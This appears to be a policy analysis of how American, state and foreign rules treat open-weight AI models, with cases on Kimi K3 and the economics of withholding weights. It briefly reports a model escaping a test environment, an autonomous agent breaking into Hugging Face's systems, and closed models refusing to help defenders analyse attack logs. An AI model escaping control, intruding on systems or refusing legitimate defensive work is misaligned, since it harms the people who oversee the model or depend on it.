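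California's law doesn't exempt open weights. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes offering it for download. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives it no power to block a release, even if the developer's own assessment finds a serious danger.

New York's RAISE Act follows much of the same pattern and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher. It would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it covered some models distilled from a larger one, even when their own training needed far less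 computation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban on release.

Illinois's SB 315 differs from the California and New York laws mainly in requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A Massachusetts proposal would also require regular independent evaluation. Such audits can show the public whether a company did what it promised, but they don't give a state the power to block the release of weights.

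These laws apply to few open-weight models so far. Even Llama 3.1 405B is below the American threshold, and Kimi K2 would have needed about 33 times as much training compute to cross it. Newer models may be closer to the threshold.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would apply nationwide and add outside checks to the approach used in state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's compute threshold and divides developers into three groups by size, based on their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months.

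| Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency report and incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a safety framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, with a report at least every six months |

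A company must pass both tests to enter a higher group. Suppose Heron's developer has spent $3 billion over three years but earned only $40 million because it gives the model away. It would not count as large, so it would need neither a safety framework nor an audit. This favours well-funded open-weight developers over closed competitors that have spent the same amount and earn money by selling access.

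The bill lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification when the change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that has sold access to a hosted model for months would therefore have to publish a new report before or when it releases the weights. This is only a duty to report, and small developers, who need no safety framework, may have few risk assessments to include.

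The FRONTIER Act counts both the original training run and later modifications by "the developer" toward a model's compute total. On one reading, a small company that fine-tunes a covered open-weight model and offers the result to customers has trained a frontier model, and would have to provide a transparency report and report incidents. The Act has no minimum like the European Commission's one-third guideline, though a new under secretary of commerce would write rules on what counts as a substantial modification.

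The same official could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even to reflect progress in algorithms. Raising it would exempt ordinary models as training budgets grow, but the official could not extend coverage to a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

The bill is unclear on marginal risk. It counts help with a weapon as catastrophic only if that help "is not publicly available", and a developer might argue that an existing open-weight model already provides it. Another clause excludes information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, but only if the source is not a foundation model. Under that clause, a developer could cite a chemistry textbook but perhaps not a rival's open model. This restriction addresses the worry that developers could justify each release by citing the previous one.

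### The power to stop a release

The July bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, provisional orders could last about 45 days and final ones 90, with the possibility of renewal. Such orders suit closed models better than open weights. An order against open weights works only if it comes before publication, and even a one-day lapse would let the developer release the weights permanently.

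The requirement that the risk be imminent is another obstacle. Before release, officials would struggle to show that a catastrophe was near, because the danger from open weights often comes from what others may do after months of retraining. By the time a catastrophe was near, the weights would already be public and could not be recalled.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that the bill left decisions about dangerous models to their developers. It also criticised the bill for overriding state laws immediately, even though the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. If Congress had passed the bill unchanged, California's reporting duties could have ended before the federal assessments began.

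An earlier Senate bill, introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, addressed the timing problem more bluntly. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would put the Department of Energy in charge of testing and forbid deployment until the developer complied. It expressly counted open-source release as deployment and set a minimum penalty of $1 million a day. In September 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a newer Senate draft that combined a duty of care, a power to block models and an override of state laws.

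### The bills of November and December 2026

Three proposals now lead the debate in Congress, and none is law. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have circulated a draft of the SAFE AI Act, with Maloy as its only Republican backer. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. None would cover weaker models, but Hashim and colleagues don't mention any exemption for advanced open-weight models in their comparison.

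The MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain a licence from the regulator before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would carry out the evaluations. For open weights, this solves the problem of imminence, because the developer must obtain permission before the irreversible step of releasing the weights. Licensing also carries the greatest risk of delay. If the regulator had too few staff, companies might wait months to release a safe model, and the developer of a free model would have little income in the meantime.

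The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the July version, it relies on outside assessors. A developer of an open-weight model could more easily argue that its own testing method was adequate, but would be less sure what the assessor would accept.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the secretary of commerce could stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the bill would include civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger protections. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. That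 is at least twice the lag that the UK institute measured, so open-weight models could match today's closed ones before those measures are in place.

The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This could burden open-weight developers more than the tests would, because they cannot monitor or correct copies on other people's machines. The effect would depend largely on whether the law treated a version retrained by someone else as the original developer's model. If it did, a cautious company might stop publishing even models that had passed every test. Otherwise, a victim might have to seek compensation from an unknown user or a small company without money.

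### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the bill would let the government block a frontier model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm. That harm would have to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and result from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

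The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to suspend a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, users and the public. For an open-weight model, those harmed could include companies that had planned to run it themselves.

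Critics focused on what the draft left out. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that it did not tell the court to consider the harm from failing to block a model. Because evaluators could certify themselves and would need no licence, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Hashim thought some provisions, including those on company security, were better than those in the July FRONTIER Act. Anthropic replied that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

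A court hearing gives a developer stronger protection against an arbitrary order. This also helps customers, whose work can be interrupted if a model is suddenly withdrawn. But the government would have little time to stop an open-weight release. An evaluator would have up to 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and Commerce would then have to prepare its case, while a developer can upload a model in an afternoon. The developer could therefore publish the weights before the hearing, making any court order useless, unless the law required it to wait for the court's decision.

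### The American rules compared

| Measure | Trigger | Duty | Consequence | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Classified cyber benchmark | Government access for up to 30 days | None in the order | Reportedly excluded in August 2026 |
| SB 53, California (in force) | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency and incident reports, plus a safety framework for large developers | Fines, but no power to block | Publication counts as deployment |
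| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Safety framework and incident reports | Fines, but no power to block | No exemption |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | More than 10^26 operations, with duties rising by developer size | Reports, audits and outside assessment | Fines and temporary emergency orders | Release of weights can require a new report |
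| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Advanced models | Outside assessment, without binding federal safety standards | Government may block dangerous models | No exemption reported |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Advanced models | Outside evaluation and approval before release | No release without approval | No exemption reported |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | Government testing against federal standards | Commerce may block release, and developers face liability | No exemption reported |
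| Anthropic's draft (leaked) | Frontier models | Outside evaluation by self-certified evaluators | A court may block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | No special rule reported |

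## How developers respond and what foreign releases change

If a rule would cover a model whose weights a developer planned to publish, the developer has five main options: test the model and publish it, delay the release, publish a weaker version, offer the model only as a service, or release the weights from another country. The choice depends on what the rule costs the developer and how much the developer gains from publication. Many open-weight developers gain little from publishing their weights.

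### What pushes a developer towards each option

Suppose a rule requires worst-case testing of Heron, the invented model, and forbids its developer to publish the weights if the result is bad. The developer already sells access to Heron as a service and would like to publish the weights too. Seeking approval is worth the cost only if:

p × (V − L) > T + D

Here p is the chance that Heron passes. V is what publication is worth to the developer in reputation, new customers and outside improvements, and L is the expected cost of legal claims. T is the extra cost of testing for open release, and D is the cost of the delay. The developer pays T and D whatever the result, but gains V only if Heron passes.

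Suppose V is $20 million, L is $2 million, T is $3 million, D is $4 million and p is 80%. The left side comes to $14.4 million and the right side to $7 million, so the developer goes ahead. If publication is worth only $8 million, the left side falls to $4.8 million and the developer keeps Heron as a service. With V at $20 million, the developer would also give up if its chance of passing fell below about 39%, even if the test and its price stayed the same.

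A developer that earns nothing from downloads is easy to deter from releasing a model. A company that sells a closed model can recover the cost of a test from its customers, while a university or start-up that gives its weights away must pay from grants or investors' money. The value of an open model goes mostly to its users, and the developer has no reason to consider their gains.

If testing is expensive, a developer has reason to release a weaker version of its model that stays exempt. Under a compute threshold, it can plan this before training, for example by stopping at 9 × 10^25 operations to stay below the American figure of 10^26. Under a capability threshold, it may learn that the model is over the limit only once the model is finished, and then has to remove an ability or train again to stay exempt.

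Delay favours selling access first and publishing the weights later, which some developers do anyway. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares five releases. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and published its largest version 264 days later. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI published the weights of Llama 3.1, R1 and gpt-oss on the day they announced them. A month-long review would have delayed those three releases more than K3's.

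Liability gives developers a reason to offer a model only as a service, because they can then correct faults and close accounts. In Commey's analysis, a laboratory chooses the form of release that gives it the most profit after subtracting the share of the harm it has to pay for. Stricter liability raises that share, which helps if companies have been publishing dangerous models to win users or undercut a competitor while others bore the harm. But the laboratory isn't paid for the benefits that outsiders get from the weights, so liability for all the harm could make it publish less than would be best for society.

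Investors who cannot tell before training starts whether a regulator will allow a developer to publish a model's weights may only finance a model that can also earn money as a closed service. Fixed tests announced in advance would reduce this problem more than a cheaper test with an unpredictable result.

Releasing weights from another country helps a developer avoid a rule only if the rule depends on where the developer is. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the European market, so a developer can't avoid it by moving its office. Moving also means relocating staff and computing power, and sending unpublished weights abroad may require permission. A US rule of January 2025 would have required export licences for the closed weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing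 Chips* explains. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded published weights, so a developer could have avoided the licence by publishing them. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule before companies had to comply.

### Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia

Meta's policy on open release has changed more than once. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an open letter that Meta could publish its models without hurting its business because it did not depend on selling access to them. Meta also acknowledged that it would benefit if many companies built on Llama, according to Commey. A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In 2026 the company kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed but planned to publish the weights of the next version.

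Regulation does not explain this history well. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B about a week before the AI Act entered into force, although the model's training compute was nearly four times the Act's threshold. Zuckerberg published his more cautious letter in July 2025, the same month the US government endorsed open-weight models in its AI Action Plan. The European duties were about to apply and may have contributed, but Zuckerberg cited safety. Meta was also spending far more on AI than a year earlier and had more reason to want income from its models.

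OpenAI publishes some weights but keeps its best models closed. It released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, two days before launching the closed model GPT-5. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and scored below OpenAI's o3 on most of the dangerous-capability tests the company ran. It could therefore attract developers who wanted a free model without replacing OpenAI's most profitable product.

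No threshold forced OpenAI to leave this gap. Selling access protects a company's subscription income and gives it data about how people use its models, whether or not secrecy makes anyone safer. A rule that covers only frontier models would rarely affect a company that already publishes only weaker ones, but it would matter more to a company that wants to publish its best model to catch up with the leaders.

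OpenAI's public position on open models is mixed. It joined the industry letter against restrictions after an initial 179 companies had signed. But Dean W. Ball, its head of strategic futures, argued that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism" (Krywko, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). Ball also thought such models discouraged investment in better ones. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) rejects both claims as misunderstandings of how markets create value.

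Nvidia earns money from open models indirectly, because people who run them need chips. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), it has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October 2026. A company with such indirect income can pay for testing even if its models are free to download. A testing rule may therefore mean that only a few large companies and the start-ups they finance publish strong open-weight models.

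### Why Chinese laboratories publish weights

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so few users that the company decided to open later ones, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that its open models were effective and cheap. Openness also solved a shortage of computing power. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions when demand for K3 outgrew its capacity, but other firms could run the model once the weights were public. Open weights also help Moonshot reach some foreign customers who would refuse to send sensitive data to a service controlled by a Chinese company.

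Alibaba, by contrast, has offered the most advanced version of its Qwen model only through its own cloud. Unlike Moonshot, Alibaba has a large cloud business that can sell access directly. Both companies work under the same government, so the reason for their different approaches is more likely commercial than legal.

The Chinese state has its own reasons to support open weights. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* describes open weights as a response to a shortage of computing power. Open models also give Chinese chipmakers models to design their chips for, and let government and military users run AI on classified data without relying on a foreign supplier that could cut them off.

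That support may not last. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) by FDD, an American think tank. FDD links this to concern about what the models can do in cyberattacks. But observers had been predicting a Chinese clampdown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the open releases kept coming. DeepSeek's three tiers suggest that companies may start to hold back their strongest models before the government tells them to.

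### The release and licence of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only through its own apps and API. In independent rankings reported by Lawfare, K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, second on the Vals AI index, and first on the Frontend Code Arena, which compares models at building web pages. Moonshot said K3 still trailed the most powerful closed models.

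Moonshot then released the weights on 27 July, together with software for running the model efficiently. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model so far. Anyone may download the 1.56-terabyte model, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. Few people can run it without renting machines, and 64 chips cost about $93,000 a month at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

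Moonshot also changed its licence. The one for Kimi K2, from July 2025, asked only that very large commercial users display the model's name, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* treats users differently depending on what they do:

- A company that runs K3 for its own staff pays nothing and needs no further permission.
- A company that builds K3 into a product must display the name "Kimi K3" if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.
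- A company that sells direct access to models, and whose group earns more than $20 million in a year, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.

Interconnected points out that almost every cloud company exceeds that last figure. In August, Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from hosting K3, though the talks were at an early stage (Reuters, via China Economic Review, *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing*, 2026). The requirement for a separate agreement also makes it doubtful that K3 counts as open under the AI Act, because the European Commission rejects licences that require one above a certain number of users.

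### The distillation dispute and the American threats

Within days of the launch, American officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 and of using Nvidia chips that US rules bar from China. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used for training.

Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models and credited its own technical work. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert said the timing made it likely that Fable 5 had no effect on K3's training. His argument does not rule out the use of older models. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that other researchers also saw no evidence for the accusation. But the officials who made the accusation have not published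 evidence that would let outsiders check it.

The dispute has little to do with a capability threshold. A model that helps people write cyberattacks is equally dangerous whether its developer copied the skill from a competitor or taught it independently. But most of the American proposals after K3's release depended on where a model came from. On 22 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations were possible responses to large-scale distillation, according to Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026). The Entity List names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with certain goods and technology without a licence. Listing Moonshot would restrict what it could buy, but would not by itself stop an American company from using K3.

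Just Security lists other ideas that officials floated:

- emergency powers to restrict business with Chinese model developers;
- a ban on Chinese models in government systems;
- warnings from intelligence agencies and financial regulators;
- duties to disclose the use of a Chinese model;
- informal pressure, such as calling users before hostile congressional committees.

The government had backed away from a similar step shortly before. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. According to Lawfare, Axios cited a source close to the administration who claimed that leading AI laboratories or their allies were lobbying for a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic said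 it opposed a blanket ban but wanted measures against distillation by companies in authoritarian states.

By mid-October the US government had neither put Moonshot on the Entity List nor banned Chinese models from the commercial market. Zhou describes two narrower proposals in Congress, neither of which had become law. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models linked to ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

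Anthropic took its own steps to make distillation harder. It restricted how customers can edit a conversation's history, limited or closed suspicious accounts, and charged for some malicious requests. The company reported that these measures cut extractable reasoning by 90 to 99%, but also reduced its revenue and caused some disruption for legitimate users. David Sacks, a prominent AI adviser to President Trump, suggested that such defences made government action less urgent.

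### Kimi K3.1 Pro, a deliberately weakened release

On 23 October 2026 Moonshot opened access through its apps and API to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose hacking skills it had deliberately reduced. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, explains that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available models could do. The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

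Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. They also lowered the model's score from above that of DeepSeek's model to below it. Under a relative threshold set at the strongest open-weight model, the original version would be covered and the released version would be exempt. Under a fixed threshold of 50%, both would be covered.

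The weaker version lost little ability in other areas. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Losing some hacking skill would hardly matter to most business customers, though a security firm might notice. Someone with the weights could try to restore the missing skill by fine-tuning, and Moonshot's figures don't show how hard that would be.

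No American or European rule required the cuts. Fear of regulation may have contributed, since Moonshot was under pressure from Washington and cybersecurity researchers had reported that K3 escaped from a test environment. The company also wanted contracts with American cloud providers, which would have more trouble selling a model with a reputation for hacking.

### What a threshold in one country can achieve

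A national threshold keeps a dangerous ability out of circulation only while no comparable foreign model is available. Suppose the United States requires approval for any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and the best Chinese open-weight model already solves 58. Blocking an American model that solves 55 would protect almost nobody, because attackers can download the Chinese one. Blocking a model that solves 70 would keep its extra hacking ability from attackers until a foreign developer releases a comparable model.

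That protection may be brief. Moonshot's open models went from 33.3% to 81% on its hacking test in about three months. A threshold rule with a long approval process could delay an American model's release until after a stronger foreign one had appeared.

Domestic developers still bear the burden. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would instead lead governments, universities and start-ups worldwide to build on Chinese models. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that Chinese companies give the weights away as a commercial strategy and sell products and services around them. Both arguments are strongest against a ban. A month of testing is unlikely to make many customers switch, but a year's wait for a licence might, and a company that has built its software around another model has little reason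 to change again.

A country can avoid favouring foreign developers by applying the same test to every model offered on its market. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes this for the United States. Both American and Chinese models would have to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and officials could withdraw a model if later tests found a new fault. China already screens models before their developers offer them to its public, though mainly for political content. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has done a preliminary analysis of K3, so foreign models can evidently be tested. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* also calls for testing but would add restrictions aimed at Chinese models.

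Equal treatment still leaves a timing problem. If a foreign developer publishes the weights before the test, a bad result can limit sales and hosting inside the country, but attackers already have the model. Moonshot's 11 days of hosted access gave American testers an early look at K3, though they couldn't fine-tune it to find the worst case. Earlier tests would require the developer's cooperation or an agreement between governments. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a neutral international testing agency and recommends that the American and Chinese governments discuss it at their AI talks in September 2026.

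### Where a rule can reach published weights

Once weights are public, a government can still put pressure on the companies that help people find and run them.

| Enforcement point | What a rule can reach | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model repositories | Official listings and casual downloads | Private copies, file sharing and foreign repositories |
| Cloud providers | Paid access, and rented machines for the largest models | Foreign clouds, private hardware and small models |
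| Chips | The training of later models, and large new data centres | Weights already trained, chips already sold and non-American chips |
| Government purchasing | Agencies and many of their suppliers | Private customers without government contracts |

Hugging Face is an American company and would have to obey an American order to remove a model, but Alibaba runs a comparable repository, ModelScope, in China. Models are also hard to remove completely because users publish fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions under other names.

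The defence bill would cover such derivatives if their weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. An investigator can often recognise a fine-tuned copy by comparing its weights with the original's. A distilled model has its own weights, so proving its origin may require the developer's records. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asks what a ban on Chinese models would mean for an American company that runs one on local servers, a start-up that has improved one, or a derivative hosted in Europe.

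Cloud providers are a stronger point of control, especially for large models. A company that needs 64 chips to run K3 will usually rent them or buy access from a host. Truth on the Market argues that the companies providing access are often best placed to deal with misuse, and that policymakers should rely on them more than on export controls. Instead of banning the model, a government could require hosts to check their customers and watch for abuse. But the reach of such a rule depends on a model's size, which is a poor guide to its danger. Gpt-oss needs only one chip, and DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1.

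K3's licence has made American hosts easier to regulate. Before it, a cloud company could download a Kimi model and sell access without dealing with Moonshot. Peter Harrell, an export controls expert and former Biden administration official, has questioned whether courts would let the government prohibit that, because a download might count as an exempt transfer of information. A revenue-sharing contract under K3's licence is plainly a transaction. Interconnected explains that the Commerce Department could try to block the contract under its rules on technology from foreign adversaries, and that sanctions on Moonshot would make it illegal. A company that downloads K3 for internal use needs no contract, so its legal position hasn't changed.

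Chip controls work more slowly. Commey points out that they may delay the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. As alternatives to Nvidia improve, the controls also have less effect on who can run a model. Feng reports that by the day after K3's weights appeared, Alibaba had said the model worked on systems built with its Zhenwu M890 chips, and engineers had adapted it to a platform using Huawei's Ascend 910C. American controls would not prevent a Chinese user from running K3 on either system.

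Rules on government purchasing can also affect which models companies use for their private customers. Under the FIREWALL bill, a software company that built its product on a Chinese model could not sell it to a federal agency. To sell to agencies, the company would have to maintain two versions or drop the Chinese model for all its customers. Zhou expects that government contractors and firms in regulated industries may reduce their use of Chinese models for this reason, even though the commercial market remains open to those models.

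### Who withholding delays

The usual argument for withholding weights is that it gives defenders time to prepare. Commey objects that it may delay defenders more than attackers. A state agency or a large criminal group can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or train its own model. A hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software usually has to wait for a model that is legal and affordable to use.

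Commey's model gives each group a rate, λ, at which it finds an adequate substitute for a withheld model, whether through theft, distillation, a foreign release or its own work. Commey assumes this rate stays constant over time, so the probability that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years.

If the model is worth q to a group, releasing the weights immediately adds, on average, this much capability at time t:

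added capability = q × e^(−λt)

The release adds the full q for members of the group who would not have found a substitute by then, and nothing for the rest. Commey uses a rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

| Group | Rate λ | Capability added after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.39q |
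| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.50q |
| Opportunists with no substitute | About 0 | Nearly q |

After a year, release has helped defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, if the model is equally useful to both. Opportunists gain the most because they lack the skill or money to look for substitutes.

In July 2026, an autonomous agent driven mainly by an internal OpenAI research model broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face asked closed commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. Its staff completed the analysis on their own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. The case shows that closed models can refuse to help defenders, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

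Comparing added capability does not settle whether to release a model. The model may be more useful for attack than for defence. With Commey's rates, adversaries gain more than defenders after a year if the model is worth at least 1.29 times as much to adversaries as to defenders. Defenders may also find substitutes faster than adversaries, the reverse of what Commey's rates assume. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds about 0.82q for adversaries and 0.22q for defenders.

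A gain in capability also differs from the harm or protection that results. A defender who finds a flaw must still write a patch, test it and persuade people to install it, while an attacker may need only one unpatched machine. If thousands of opportunists gain nearly the full benefit, the damage they do could exceed the damage defenders prevent, and a developer cannot undo publication.

Commey adds these considerations and compares four policies: permanent control, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with few restrictions. With the starting values, early access for defenders does slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publication with safeguards is best in 43.6%, early access in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and publication with few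 restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they change with the range of assumptions tested. Permanent control is best in 32.3% of cases with a wider range and in 7.7% with a narrower one.

Early access helps only if the selected defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. With Commey's starting values, this takes defenders about five months on average. A 30-day head start then succeeds about 18% of the time, and a one-year head start about 70%. A short staged release may therefore satisfy a rule without protecting many systems, unless the defenders are unusually quick.

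Nobody has measured the rates. The UK institute measured the lag between closed and open models on cyber tasks, but that lag is between release dates, and λ depends on when a particular group can use a substitute. A hospital, for example, may need many more months to start using a new model.

Foreign releases raise every group's rate. Suppose they become frequent enough to add 2 to each. After a year, publishing an equally capable domestic model would add only about 0.05q for sophisticated adversaries and 0.07q for defenders. Opportunists would gain about 0.14q instead of nearly all of q, because they too could download the foreign model. Withholding the domestic model would then protect much less. This holds only for skills where the foreign model is just as good and for people with the hardware to run it.

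## What companies gain from open-weight models

On 24 July 2026, Microsoft and 24 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter against restrictions on open models. They argued that open weights let a company save the most expensive models for the hardest problems and use cheaper ones for everything else. Open weights would also let a company control its data, adapt a model to its needs and avoid depending on a single supplier. They said competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers would lower prices. The letter gives no figures for any of these benefits.

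Many of the signatories would earn more if open models spread. Nvidia and Dell sell hardware, Microsoft rents out computing power, and Meta, Mistral and Reflection AI publish weights. A longer list that Microsoft posted later adds Amazon, Google and specialist hosting firms such as Together AI. It also includes Uber, Spotify and Siemens, which are more likely to buy AI models than to sell them. Anthropic is on neither list. Databricks, Vercel and Mozilla, which are also signatories, publish much of the data on how companies use open models.

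### Prices through a hosting firm

A company that uses an open-weight model through a hosting firm pays per token. The developer has already paid for the training, so the host's main cost is running the model, and several hosts can sell access to the same one. OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to models from dozens of developers, had 131 companies serving models by November 2026, up from 78 a year earlier.

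Average prices can be estimated from OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). In the week of 9 November, automated agents on the platform paid an average of $0.12 per million tokens. Agents accounted for 79% of tokens that month but only 54% of spending, so the average for all users was higher. Open-weight models handled 73% of tokens, while closed models took nearly three-quarters of the money, or about 73%:

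- all models: $0.12 × 0.79 / 0.54 ≈ $0.18 per million tokens
- open-weight models: $0.18 × 0.27 / 0.73 ≈ $0.07
- closed models: $0.18 × 0.73 / 0.27 ≈ $0.49

By this estimate, customers paid about seven times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones. Both prices are low because agents mostly reread text that the host has already stored. Compared with stored input, new input costs nearly 8 times as much and output costs 28 times as much. The difference between closed and open-weight models is slightly smaller at Vercel, which runs a similar service. In July 2026, open-weight models handled 36% of Vercel's tokens and accounted for nearly 9% of spending, so closed models cost nearly six times as much per token.

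Much of this difference comes from customers choosing smaller or weaker models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares list prices for models of similar ability. At the start of September, the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a general index at 60% of its price, and two points below Anthropic's Fable 5 at 30% of its price. A company that wants nearly the best quality can therefore save 40% to 70%, and one that accepts lower quality can save more.

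Closed models also kept a clear lead on some kinds of work. On a test of professional tasks graded by experts, Mozilla puts Fable 5 ahead of Kimi K3 by 92 rating points, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63% of the time. On a test that requires finding several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%.

A model with a lower price per token can also cost more per success if it fails more often. Suppose a closed model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while an open model costs $0.40 and succeeds 60% of the time. Each success costs $1.11 with the closed model and $0.67 with the open one. But if checking each attempt takes $1 worth of an employee's time, those costs rise to $2.22 and $2.33, making the closed model slightly cheaper. For this reason, Databricks, a data company whose software gives customers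 access to both kinds of model, compares coding models by cost per task.

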